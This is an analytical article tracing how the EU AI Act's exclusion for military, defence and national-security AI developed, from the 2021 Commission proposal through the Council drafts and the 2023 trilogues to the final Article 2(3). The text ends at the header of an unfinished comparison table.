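# How the EU AI Act came to exclude military, defence and national-security AI

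## The Commission's 2021 proposal and the treaty rules behind it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires disclosure when people interact with certain kinds of AI. Article 2(3) excludes any AI system that someone sells, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The first draft, which came with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* of April 2021, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and the references to defence and national security were added later.

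A system that falls under Article 2(3) is excluded from the whole Act, including its bans, high-risk requirements and supervision, so the choice of a single word in that provision can matter a good deal.

### How the EU makes a regulation

A regulation is a law that binds directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021), a public dossier on the AI Act, lists the act under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, may write the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union then work on the text separately. In the Parliament, which is directly elected, a committee prepares amendments under a lead member, the rapporteur, and the full house votes on them. The Council represents the national governments, whose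 officials go through the draft in a working party. The member state that holds the Council's six-month Presidency writes compromise texts, and the member states' ambassadors, meeting as a committee known as Coreper, prepare the decision for ministers. The Council agrees on a position, called its general approach, before it negotiates with the Parliament.

Parliament and the Council rarely want the same text, so their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to settle the differences. Parliament and the Council must then both adopt the result. The Council normally does so by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so a single government cannot veto a law of this kind.

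At the start of this procedure, the Council and the Parliament assigned the AI Act to bodies that deal with technology and markets. According to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2021), the working party on telecommunications began examining the proposal in April 2021, under the Portuguese Presidency, and continued under the Slovenian Presidency from July. The Parliament announced that the proposal would go to its committee on the internal market and consumer protection, which chose the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur. The final regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

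A regulation's articles contain its binding rules, and the numbered recitals before them give the reasons for those rules. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital cannot create duties or override a clear article. In the 2021 draft, the rule on military AI in Article 2(3) did not match the reason given for it in recital 12.

### What the treaties provide

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and each law must name its legal basis, the treaty article that authorises it. The EU's two main treaties have equal rank. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains most of the law-making powers, and the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out the Union's principles, institutions and foreign policy.

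The Commission based the AI Act on two articles of the TFEU. Article 114 allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states, can function. The Commission argued that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that differing national rules would split the market and leave companies unsure of their obligations. Most of the Act rests on this article. Article 16 gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data and lets the EU legislate on how its own bodies, and member states acting within the scope of EU law, process such data. The Commission needed it for a smaller group of rules, notably the limits on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance as they pass through public places. Article 16 also allows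 for separate data rules, under Article 39 TEU, where member states act within the EU's foreign and security policy.

Neither legal basis mentions armed forces or intelligence services. The treaty language on those subjects is in the TEU, in two quite different places.

One of the treaty rules behind the proposal is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of its member states, including territorial integrity, law and order and the safeguarding of national security, and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article does not define national security or use the words "military" or "defence". How far it keeps EU law away from what states do in the name of national security is disputed, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the question.

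The other is the chapter on the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP) in Title V. The CFSP covers all areas of foreign policy and all questions relating to the Union's security, including the gradual framing of a common defence policy. Under Articles 24 and 31, the European Council (heads of state or government) and the Council (ministers) take the decisions, as a rule unanimously. Both articles contain the sentence "The adoption of legislative acts shall be excluded", so the EU cannot use this chapter to pass a regulation like the AI Act. The Parliament has no vote on CFSP decisions, and the Court of Justice has jurisdiction over them only in narrow cases.

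That bar limits what the EU can do under the CFSP chapter, but it does not expressly settle whether a law with another legal basis, such as Article 114, may cover a product that soldiers use. Under Article 40 TEU, CFSP decisions must not encroach on the Union's other powers, and the use of those powers must not encroach on the CFSP.

Articles 42 to 46 set up the Common Security and Defence Policy, the part of the CFSP that gives the Union civilian and military means for missions outside its territory, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The member states supply the people and equipment. Article 43 lists the tasks, which range from disarmament and rescue work to the use of combat forces in crisis management. Article 44 lets the Council entrust a mission to a group of willing states, Article 45 describes the work of the European Defence Agency, and Article 46 governs closer military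 cooperation among some members. Article 42 also requires member states to help a member under armed attack, and provides for a full common defence only if the European Council unanimously decides on one.

National armies nonetheless remain national bodies, not EU ones. When an air force patrols its own country's airspace, or a government independently sends troops abroad, it acts under national authority and outside any EU mission.

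### The wording of April 2021

The proposal excluded military AI in one sentence: the regulation "shall not apply to AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Without that sentence, armies would have had no general exemption, because the draft's definition of a provider, the person or body that develops a system or has it developed, expressly included public authorities. The European Commission explained that the definitions covered both public and private operators.

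Under the phrase "developed or used", a system built only for the armed forces was exempt because of its development, and a system built for general sale could be exempt because of its use. Read literally, this wording exempted a surveillance tool developed only for an army even if a police force later took it over. The Council of the European Union's first redraft, the *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dealt with this by adding to the recital that such a system falls under the regulation once someone uses it for other purposes.

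The word "exclusively" kept mixed-use systems within the proposal's scope. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff paper that accompanied the proposal, states that "dual-use" goods with AI features, meaning those that can serve both military and civil purposes, would fall within the scope of the initiative. A drone manufacturer that sold the same image-recognition system to farmers and to an army could not have used the army's purchase to avoid the rules altogether.

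Neither the draft's list of defined terms nor the treaty chapter cited in the recital defined "military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties organisation based in The Hague, found that the chapter mentions military "assets", "means", "capabilities" and "expenditures", and decisions with "military or defence implications", but not military purposes. The organisation also noted that the "or" suggests that military and defence are different things. If so, the later addition of "defence" to Article 2(3) was a substantive change.

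The military exclusion in Article 2(3) probably changed little for weapons. The draft attached its main duties to AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and to uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, among them biometric identification, employment, law enforcement and border control. Warfare was not one of the eight, and the Commission could add only new uses within those areas. A system that selects targets for a missile would therefore most likely have faced no high-risk requirements even without Article 2(3). The exclusion mattered more for ordinary tools used by armed forces, such as software that ranks applicants for officer training or cameras that identify people near a base. Because the draft did not define military purposes, it left open whether ranking applicants counted as one.

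The draft had no exclusion for national security, which neither Article 2(3) nor recital 12 mentioned. At least two of its provisions dealt with matters close to the work of security services. Its definition of a law enforcement authority included bodies that protect against threats to public security in the course of preventing or prosecuting crime, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed to the argument that an intelligence service could meet that description. The draft also allowed the use of real-time biometric identification to prevent a terrorist attack, but normally only after a court or an independent authority had approved it. These provisions do not show that the Commission meant to regulate intelligence services. The treaties rank above any regulation, so Article 4(2) TEU would have applied whether or not the AI Act repeated it. But a service that wanted to stay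 outside the Act would have had to argue from the treaty.

### A reason that did not fit the rule

Under Recital 12, the regulation was to apply to the EU's own institutions and agencies when they provide or use AI. Military systems were to be excluded "where" their use belonged to the "exclusive remit" of the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). The article did not contain this condition.

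A program that helps a national air force identify aircraft over its own territory is exclusively military, so the article excluded it. The recital's reason for the exclusion did not clearly apply, since the air force is not carrying out EU foreign policy. Both the article and the recital covered the same program when used in an EU military mission abroad. The recital's reason could also cover uses that the article did not. The Common Security and Defence Policy also uses civilian staff, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked what would happen if a civilian team on an EU operation used remote biometric identification. Such a use belongs to the CFSP but is hard to call military, and the article excluded only military purposes.

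The phrase "exclusive remit" added to the difficulty because the TFEU lists the fields in which only the Union may legislate, such as the customs union, and the CFSP is not among them. Member states keep their own foreign and defence policies alongside it. The drafters presumably meant matters that only the CFSP chapter governs, but that still leaves unclear which military uses those are.

A court would probably have followed the article, which was clear on this point, and left all exclusively military AI outside the Act. A lawyer who wanted a narrower exclusion could still have used the recital to argue that "military purposes" meant purposes within the CFSP. That reading would have brought national forces under the Act. A subordinate clause in a preamble is weak support for such a large result, and nothing else in the proposal suggests that the Commission intended it.

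One possible explanation is that the drafters were thinking mainly of bodies such as the European Defence Agency. The condition makes good sense for these bodies, and it comes straight after the rule for EU institutions. The Commission's preparatory papers suggest a simpler explanation.

The Commission had set military AI aside before there was any draft law. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020 to set out policy options, stated that it did not address the development and use of AI for military purposes, but gave no reason. The 1,215 contributions to the public consultation that followed therefore responded to a plan that already left the subject out. The explanatory memorandum of 2021 justifies the legal basis, the choice of a regulation and the costs to business at some length, but it never explains the military exclusion and omits it from its summary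 of the part of the law that contains Article 2.

The European Commission gave a reason only in the impact assessment, in one sentence and a footnote. It wrote that exclusively military uses remained outside the initiative "due to its implications for the Common Foreign and Security Policy", and added in the footnote that Title V TEU "would be applicable" to such uses. This reason concerns which part of the treaties governs military AI. The Commission did not argue here that military AI is less dangerous, that armies need secrecy, or that other law already controls it, and it did not cite Article 4(2) TEU. The sentence appears in the section that sets the scope of the study, so the Commission had already excluded military uses when it compared its policy options, which ranged from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system.

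The footnote probably explains the mismatch, because it treats exclusively military use as a matter for Title V without distinguishing EU missions from national forces. If that is right, the article and the recital cover the same ground, and the recital's "where" merely explains the rule. But the assumption is doubtful because, as the air force example shows, much of what national armies do has no connection with the CFSP. The Commission had justified a rule for all military AI with a treaty chapter that governs only some of it. The Slovenian Presidency kept the rule but deleted the justification in the compromise text it drafted in November 2021 for discussion among the governments.

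## How the Council added national security and defence, 2021 to 2022

The Slovenian Presidency announced the AI Act's exclusion of national security in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* of 22 November 2021, as the main change to the scope of the law, and wrote it into Article 2(3) a week later. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work* mentioned the exclusion ahead of the ministers' meeting of 3 December 2021. Accounts of the Act often trace it to the general approach that ministers adopted a year later, in December 2022. During 2022 the governments mostly discussed how to word the exclusion, and the wording grew considerably broader.

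### What governments asked for in autumn 2021

In October 2021 Slovenia asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 articles of the Commission's proposal, and 18 states replied. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 18 November, contains 17 of the replies. At least eight governments wanted the law to exclude national security explicitly: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. There may have been more, because the Council removed some entries before releasing the paper.

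Most of the eight member states gave a short reason based on the division of powers between the EU and its members. The Netherlands called national security "an exclusive member state competence", and Belgium, Estonia, Latvia and Spain cited Article 4(2) TEU, which leaves national security to each member state. They wrote little about what harm complying with the Act would do to an intelligence service.

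If the treaty already kept national security outside the EU's powers, an express exclusion was arguably unnecessary. The Commission seems to have thought so. According to France, the Commission held that the subject was outside the regulation "by nature", but several institutions feared that the EU's Court of Justice would disagree unless the text mentioned it. Sweden cited recent judgments of the Court and concluded that Article 4(2) alone "may not be sufficient" to keep national measures outside an EU law. Both governments therefore saw the express wording as a safeguard in case the Court rejected the treaty argument.

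France suggested something milder than an exclusion: a sentence in the preamble stating that the regulation "is without prejudice to Article 4(2) of the TEU". A without-prejudice clause leaves national powers unchanged but does not exempt any class of AI system from the law, so a court would still have to decide what those powers cover. France was open to other phrasing. Latvia asked for both an exclusion and a without-prejudice clause.

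Czechia, Denmark and Sweden wanted to go further than adding national security to the list. All three also named defence, which the Commission's text did not mention, and they objected to different limits in that text:

- Czechia thought "exclusively" too strict. Its example was an AI system for air and space defence that could also be used against a natural object on a collision course with Earth. It proposed to exclude systems used "predominantly" for national security or defence. It also complained that a security agency would escape the rules only if it built a system in-house, and would face them if it bought one on the market. "This concept is not acceptable", it wrote.
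- Sweden argued that very few systems are developed only for national security or defence, and that an exclusion limited to such systems would miss most of what the services use.
- Denmark wanted the exclusion to apply whether a public or a private body carried out the work, and wanted governments to be free to withhold information whose disclosure would harm their security.

Not all member states supported the exclusion. Malta said military systems should "likewise be captured by this Regulation", and that any exemption should come only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. Poland wanted the exclusion not to cover military systems that affected civilian life. Slovakia asked for an opinion from the Council's lawyers on whether the proposal's legal bases were sufficient, and named private companies supplying AI to security bodies as one problem area. Finland asked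 only that the text clarify how it applied to national security systems.

### The Slovenian draft

Article 2(3) of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* of 29 November 2021 excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". Belgium and Estonia had proposed exactly this sentence, but that is weak evidence of copying, since anyone adding national security to the Commission's text would probably have used the same words. Recital 12 of the Slovenian Presidency's text is better evidence, because it dealt with two points Estonia had raised. Estonia had asked the Council to explain that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons and to clarify that civilian use of a military system stays within the regulation.

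The Presidency also deleted the Commission's condition that tied military use to the CFSP, so the preamble no longer suggested that the Act might cover national armies. The Presidency instead justified the exclusion by writing that public international law governs the defence policies of the member states and the Union. It concluded that this law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities.

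The argument has some merit for weapons, because international humanitarian law already regulates whom a soldier may attack and by what means, and it also binds states outside the EU. It provides much less regulation for the "other AI systems" that the same sentence included. For example, it has no rules on whether software that ranks applicants for officer training treats women fairly, and the recital gave no separate reason for excluding such software.

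For national security, the Presidency relied on Article 4(2) TEU alone. Its progress report a week earlier had instead cited Article 4(2) TFEU, a provision on shared powers. Under the recital, a military system used for other purposes would fall back under the regulation, but there was no such sentence for national security systems. The preamble therefore left unclear whether the Act would apply if an intelligence service passed a surveillance tool to the police.

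The draft gave Estonia and Belgium what they had asked for but only partly satisfied Czechia and Sweden. It kept the word "exclusively", still left out defence, and did not mention private contractors.

### Objections in spring 2022

France took over the Presidency in January 2022 and redrafted most of the remaining articles. It circulated a consolidated text on 15 June, according to Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation that publishes Council documents. Article 2(3) of that text kept the Slovenian wording, so France did not widen the exclusion in the article itself during its six months in charge of the draft.

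Civil society groups had started to object by then. On 23 March 2022, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called the exclusion of AI for national security and military purposes "worrying" in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022). It proposed three sets of amendments, the second of which concerned the Act's scope, and asked for safeguards on such systems.

The Council's reasons largely concerned which body may make the rules and whether other law was better suited, while the organisation's objection was about what protection people would have if the AI Act did not apply. Article 4(2) TEU assigns responsibility for national security but contains no rules for AI, so a person wrongly flagged by an intelligence service would depend on national law and any applicable human rights law. Malta's proposal of a consultation and an impact assessment before any exemption would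 have partly met this concern, but none of the Council's later drafts included it.

### The Czech options and the July draft

Czechia, which had criticised the wording most sharply in 2021, took over the Presidency in July 2022. Before its term began, it set out the choices in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), dated 17 June. Czechia reported that "a vast majority" in the Council strongly supported explicitly excluding national security, but that there were calls to clarify the concept. It offered four versions of Article 2(3). Governments could keep the Slovenian text, or delete "exclusively" from it. They could also replace "developed or used" with "placed on the market or put into service", with or without "exclusively". Czechia reasoned that development was outside the regulation anyway, and warned that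 deleting "exclusively" could make it unclear which systems were excluded.

Governments discussed the paper on 5 July. The Czech Presidency explained in the introduction to a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), that it had chosen the options with the widest support on each topic. But its 15 July text also contained a good deal that was in none of the four options.

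The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reproduces the July wording of Article 2(3). The article excluded systems placed on the market or put into service for activities "which fall outside the scope of Union law", and "in any event" for activities concerning military, defence or national security, "regardless of the type of entity carrying ...". The July wording added "defence" and the phrase about the type of entity to the article.

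The exclusion in the July draft was probably modelled on the one in the Council's position of 10 February 2021 on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. Czechia had quoted the ePrivacy exclusion in the comments of autumn 2021, and Sweden had asked for a clause modelled on it. It covered activities outside the scope of Union law and, "in any event", measures and data processing concerning national security and defence, "regardless of who is carrying out those operations". The July draft had the same three parts in the same order, with "military" added. The recital's wording on whether the body is "a public or private entity" resembles Denmark's suggestion.

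Czechia had argued that a data law was a suitable model for a law on products because AI systems are a special class of product that mainly processes data, so the exclusions in the two fields should match. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already excludes activities outside the scope of Union law, but that phrase alone leaves a court to work out from the treaties where Union law ends. The words "in any event" avoid this question by excluding national security and defence whether or not they fall within that scope. Sweden wanted this because it had doubts about Article 4(2).

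The words about the type of entity mattered because security services buy software from companies and may depend on private firms to run it. Without those words, someone could have argued that the exclusion covered a ministry but not its contractor.

The ePrivacy proposal never became law. The Parliament and the Council had not agreed on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The formula therefore came into the AI Act negotiations from a text that only the Council had endorsed.

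The July draft also extended the exclusion to systems located outside the EU whose output was used inside it for an excluded activity. An example would be an analysis that an allied intelligence service produced with its own AI. A new Article 2(3a) freed bodies that carried out military, defence or national security activities from the duties of users. The Presidency also filled the gap in the Slovenian recital by stating that a national security system used for law enforcement or public security would come under the regulation, and that the body using it would have to make it comply.

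Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers to update definitions and uses* that a majority of member states welcomed the exclusion of national security, while several wanted more clarity on what it covered. Written comments were due by 2 September. One government proposed a narrower definition of AI in its comments but suggested no change to Article 2(3) or recital 12. This is consistent with broad acceptance of the exclusion, although one reply cannot establish it.

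### From marketing to use

The July wording left a gap in the exclusion. The Commission's 2021 text had excluded systems "developed or used" for military purposes, but the new Article 2(3) referred only to placing systems on the market and putting them into service. Article 2(3a) dealt with use separately. It removed the duties of users but did not mention the Act's bans, some of which also applied to use. A security service might therefore have been exempt from users' duties for a system but still banned from using it.

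The Presidency closed the gap in its fourth draft, which the Council of the EU circulated on 19 October 2022. The draft added "use" to Article 2(3) and deleted Article 2(3a) as no longer necessary. PYMNTS reported that this clarified that the exemption applied to any use, not only to placing on the market. In one sense the change restored what the Commission had written in 2021, but the exclusion now applied to each use of a system, even if the same system had other users.

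Under the revised recital, a system sold for civilian or police purposes fell outside the regulation when someone used it, "with or without modification", for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to police forces and to an intelligence service. The company must make the software comply with the Act because it sells it partly for policing, which the Act covers. The police must follow the rules for users, but the intelligence service and any contractor running the software on its behalf need not. If the service lends its system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

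The main changes to Article 2(3) were as follows.

| Draft | Excluded purposes | Required link to the purpose | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Military | Developed or used exclusively for it | Not specified |
| Slovenian, 29 November 2021 | Military, national security | Developed or used exclusively for it | Not specified |
| Czech, 15 July 2022 | Military, defence, national security, other activities outside Union law | Placed on the market or put into service for it | Any type of entity |
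| Czech, 19 October 2022 | As in July | Placed on the market, put into service or used for it | Any type of entity |

The October recital also gave fuller reasons. For national security, it cited Article 4(2) TEU. It also cited the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that govern it, a reason the Presidency had first added in July. This was the closest the Council came to a practical justification, though it did not name an operation that the Act would have hindered. For military and defence purposes, the Presidency kept the argument from international law and added Article 4(2), although that article mentions neither "military" nor "defence". It also brought back a reference to Title V TEU, this time to its chapter on the common defence policy, as part of the explanation for the exclusion and no longer as a condition for it.

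These changes mattered most for ordinary products used by security services. In 2021 a government had to show that a system served only military or national security purposes, but by October 2022 it had to show this only for the particular use. The drafts excluded counter-terrorism operations by an intelligence service but not those by the police. Because the drafts did not define national security, the line between the two depended on how a government classified the work.

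### The general approach and the French remark

Ambassadors settled the text in Coreper on 18 November 2022. Agence Europe reported the position as adopted that day, with exemptions that confirmed "the will of a number of Member States". Ministers formally adopted the general approach on 6 December, when the Council of the EU issued its press release. Article 2(3) kept the substance of the October wording. eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* summarised the result as excluding national security, defence and military purposes.

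According to leaked records of Coreper meetings, France told the other ambassadors on 18 November that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", and eight states later backed its position. Investigate Europe, a team of investigative journalists, published an account of the records in January 2025.

When France made the remark, national security had been in Article 2(3) for almost a year, and the October text already covered any use by any type of entity. This contradicts the article's explanation, which assumes that the draft exempted only the military and that France wanted national security added. France also spoke of maintaining the exclusion, which implies that it already existed. The remark makes more sense as a warning about the coming negotiations with the Parliament, in which the Council's negotiators might have come under pressure to give up the exclusion.

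Records of this kind are good evidence of how strongly a government felt, which official compromise texts rarely show. France had been willing to accept a without-prejudice clause in October 2021, so its language in November 2022 suggests that its position had hardened, or at least that it took a firmer line in meetings than in writing. But France made the remark on the day the ambassadors settled the text, so neither the remark nor any later support can explain how the wording got there. The written comments of 2021 are better evidence of that. They show that at least eight other governments asked for an express exclusion when France was still proposing something weaker.

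## Parliament's position and the 2023 negotiations that produced the final text

In 2023 the pressure that France seems to have expected came from the Parliament, whose negotiators would not accept the Council's wording on national security. The Spanish Presidency spent the autumn looking for alternative wording. By early December the Council itself had tabled a text that excluded only military and defence systems, but six weeks later the exclusion covered national security again.

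### What the Parliament adopted

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. Its amendments, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), left Article 2(3) as the Commission had proposed it in 2021, so the Act would exclude only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Members also kept the Commission's recital 12, including its condition about the Common Foreign and Security Policy. They changed only one word in the recital, replacing "user" with "deployer", the Parliament's term for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority.

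In November 2023, the Council of the EU circulated a negotiating table that sets the institutions' texts side by side. The Parliament's cell for Article 2(3) is empty, which most likely means that the Parliament had no amendment to it, since the table marks the Parliament's deletions with the word "deleted".

On paper, the Parliament agreed with the Council about weapons but not about intelligence services. It did not try to bring exclusively military AI under the Act, as Malta had wanted in 2021. But its text had no exclusion for defence or national security, and it kept the word "exclusively", which the Council had removed.

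The list of banned practices in Article 5 probably explains much of the Parliament's resistance. The Parliament wanted to ban all use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Article 2(3) takes a system out of the whole Act, including the bans, so the Council's wording would have let intelligence services use this technology in public places even if the Parliament won its ban.

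In October 2020 the Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission for a framework of ethical principles for AI, and in January 2021 it adopted another on military and civil uses of AI under international law. Both came before the Commission's proposal, and the Council added the national-security exclusion only in November 2021. The resolutions may reflect a general outlook, but they cannot have been a response to that exclusion, so they add little to this explanation.

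### The search for a compromise

Negotiators held the first trilogue immediately after the vote on 14 June and a second on 18 July, when they settled some of the less controversial parts of the Act. In a note of 25 September, published by the Council of the EU, the Presidency turned to Article 2(3). It asked the ambassadors in Coreper whether the Council could "move towards the EP's position" and proposed a "minor alignment" with the Data Act, an EU law on data access and use.

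The Data Act was a sensible source of wording because the Parliament and the Council had already agreed on its text. Only the Council had ever supported the ePrivacy formula behind the Council's exclusion.

The September draft still excluded military, defence and national security activities. It dropped the words "any event", which the Council had used to exclude these activities whether or not they fell outside Union law. It also replaced any entity "carrying out those activities" with entities "entrusted by the Member States to carry out tasks", so a contractor would have needed a task from a government to qualify for the exclusion. The new phrase ended with "those competences", although the draft had not mentioned any competences. The Presidency had probably copied the end of the Data Act's sentence without its beginning.

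The third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on the Act's scope or on how to classify high-risk systems.

On 17 October the Presidency set out two further options in a note published by the Council of the EU. They were part of a package in which the Council would accept some of the Parliament's additional bans, and systems covered by the remaining bans would count as high-risk.

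- The first option was a without-prejudice clause for both defence and national security. The Act would leave intact the "competences and responsibility of the Member States" in these fields, "in line with EU law". France had suggested something similar for national security in October 2021. Extending it to defence would have cost armies their express exclusion, and they too would have had to argue from the treaties.
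- The second option kept the Council's exclusion for defence and used "more flexible wording" for national security, possibly from the Data Act. The recitals could also mention the relevant case law.

The fourth trilogue, on 24 October, produced a deal on classifying high-risk systems but none on bans, law enforcement or national security. Six technical meetings with the Parliament followed, and between 9 and 23 November the Presidency consulted governments in meetings and by questionnaire.

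The Presidency then chose the second option. In its note of 24 November, it told the ambassadors that it was "imperative to spell out this exception" because doubts might remain about what national security meant. But it also wrote that the Parliament "appears to have no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording, and it proposed splitting the paragraph in two.

The first part, a without-prejudice clause, stated that the Act did not apply to areas outside Union law and "shall not affect the competences of the Member States" concerning public security or national security. The second part excluded AI systems for military or defence activities, in substance as the Council had agreed in 2022.

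The split would have given intelligence services more to prove. Under the Council's 2022 text, a service had to show only that it was using a system for national security. Under the November text, it would also have had to show that applying the Act would affect a national competence or that its activity lay outside Union law, and a court could have disagreed on either point.

The November text went further than the Council's own position in one respect, by adding public security. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting the public against threats to public security, so a police force might have tried to rely on the clause. But the clause did not exclude police systems, and the same note contained detailed rules for police use of AI. It is very unlikely that the Presidency meant such a short clause to undo those rules.

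The Presidency put the text on the agenda for the ambassadors' meeting of 29 November and asked whether they "would have the flexibility to accept" it. On the same day, 16 organisations, including Access Now, European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, sent the governments an open letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). They argued that a "blanket exemption" for national security would also give authorities a loophole for policing and border control. They did not mention military or defence systems. Their complaint applied more to the Council's 2022 position than to the Presidency's latest draft, which had already replaced the blanket exemption with a weaker clause.

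Ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, Agence Europe reported in *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. The Council kept the split in the text it tabled a week later, which suggests that governments had accepted it, at least as a basis for negotiation.

### The December trilogue

The fifth trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe reported that negotiators spent the first 22 hours mainly on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They left the bans and national security until Friday, and the Council "seemed to have the upper hand" on both.

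During the talks the Council presented a written proposal, which the German news site netzpolitik.org published in full. As reproduced by Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, its version of Article 2(3) had three parts:

- The Act would not apply outside EU law and would be "without prejudice to the competences of the Member States concerning national security".
- It would not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military or defence purposes", whatever the type of entity.
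- It would not apply to systems outside the EU market whose output someone used in the Union for military or defence purposes.

Negotiators had removed the reference to public security and restored the word "exclusively". The Parliament's text had contained that word all along, so restoring it was probably a concession by the Council.

Henning also describes a split among the Parliament's negotiators. Dragoș Tudorache, the liberal negotiator, seems to have supported the Council's demands for a time, while Brando Benifei opposed them. Most of those demands concerned biometric surveillance and policing, so the split is weak evidence of either man's position on Article 2(3).

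### How national security came back

Summaries of the December deal match the Council's written proposal. eucrim's *AI Act* lists systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes among those outside the law, and separately notes that the Act should not affect national security competences. Agence Europe also mentioned military and defence uses, including by outside contractors. The final law, however, excludes national-security uses as well as military and defence ones.

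The negotiators reached a political agreement before the text was finished, and technical meetings were due to follow. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, a comment published days after the deal, predicted "more behind-the-scenes negotiations on precise wording". Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy of the consolidated text circulated by an Austrian law firm, is dated 21 January 2024. In that version, Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also keeps the separate clause on national competences.

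National security therefore most likely returned to the exclusion between 8 December and 21 January. The negotiators may have agreed on it on the Friday night and the summaries omitted it, but this seems less likely because eucrim's summary carefully separates military and defence systems from national security.

It is unclear who asked for the change. Many rows in the January draft carry a label showing whether the wording came from the Commission, the Parliament or the Council, but the row for Article 2(3) has none. The change may have been made to keep the article consistent with the draft's recital. That recital closely follows the Council's 2022 version, which gives reasons for excluding all three purposes, and would have made little sense beside an article that excluded only two. It is equally possible that a government insisted on the change. Either way, the change was substantive,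 because it gave intelligence services the express exclusion that the Parliament had refused in November.

The Parliament did gain a change in wording. The Council's 2022 text had excluded national security activities without the word "exclusively", and the final text applies that word to national security too. This looks like a trade, although the negotiators may never have treated it as one.

Belgium, which held the Presidency from January 2024, presented the final text to the governments that month. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* reported that several delegations asked for clarification and that some countries, led by France, were still seeking changes. Ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* said there were few last-minute changes.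 The Parliament adopted the text in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote.

### The final wording, clause by clause

The final Article 2(3) has three subparagraphs, and each does a different job.

The first subparagraph repeats that the Act does not apply outside Union law and does not affect member states' competences concerning national security. This holds whatever type of entity a member state entrusts with national-security tasks, so a private company can benefit, but only if a government has given it the work.

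The second subparagraph contains the exclusion. As quoted in legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), it applies to a system "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on the particular sale or use, the same product can be outside the Act for one use but subject to it for another. The phrase "with or without modification" means that the exclusion can still apply when a service adapts a civilian product.

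This subparagraph applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and it does not require a government to have entrusted the entity with a task. Read literally, it could cover a company that acts for defence purposes on its own initiative. Vogiatzoglou argues that including private actors conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act otherwise covers AI systems outside the EU when their output is used inside it. The third subparagraph keeps the Council's 2022 exclusion for such output but adds the word "exclusively", so the output must be used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a US company uses its own AI to analyse satellite images for a European army, and the army also passes the results to border police for ordinary checks, the use is no longer exclusive.

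The word "exclusively" is the most difficult part of the article. Recital 24 omits the word from its opening sentence (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). The rest of the recital keeps the Council's October 2022 rules for mixed uses. A provider that also sells a system for civilian or police purposes must comply with the Act, but military and security bodies may still use that system without being subject to the Act.

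The recital suggests that "exclusively" refers to each sale or use of a system, not to everything the system ever does. Otherwise, an intelligence service would lose the exclusion if a police force bought the same software. This reading is sensible and fits the words "in so far".

Neither the article nor the recital expressly covers a single use with two purposes, such as a search for a suspect that an intelligence service and the police run together. An exclusion for "exclusively" national security purposes should not cover such a search, because the search also serves law enforcement. A government that wanted to avoid the Act could argue that the main purpose was national security. In 2021 Czechia proposed the word "predominantly", which would have supported that argument, but the final text does not contain it.

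### One face recognition system under four texts

To see the differences, suppose a company sells the same face recognition system to an army, an intelligence service and a police force, and each uses it only for its own work.

| Text | Company | Army | Intelligence service | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
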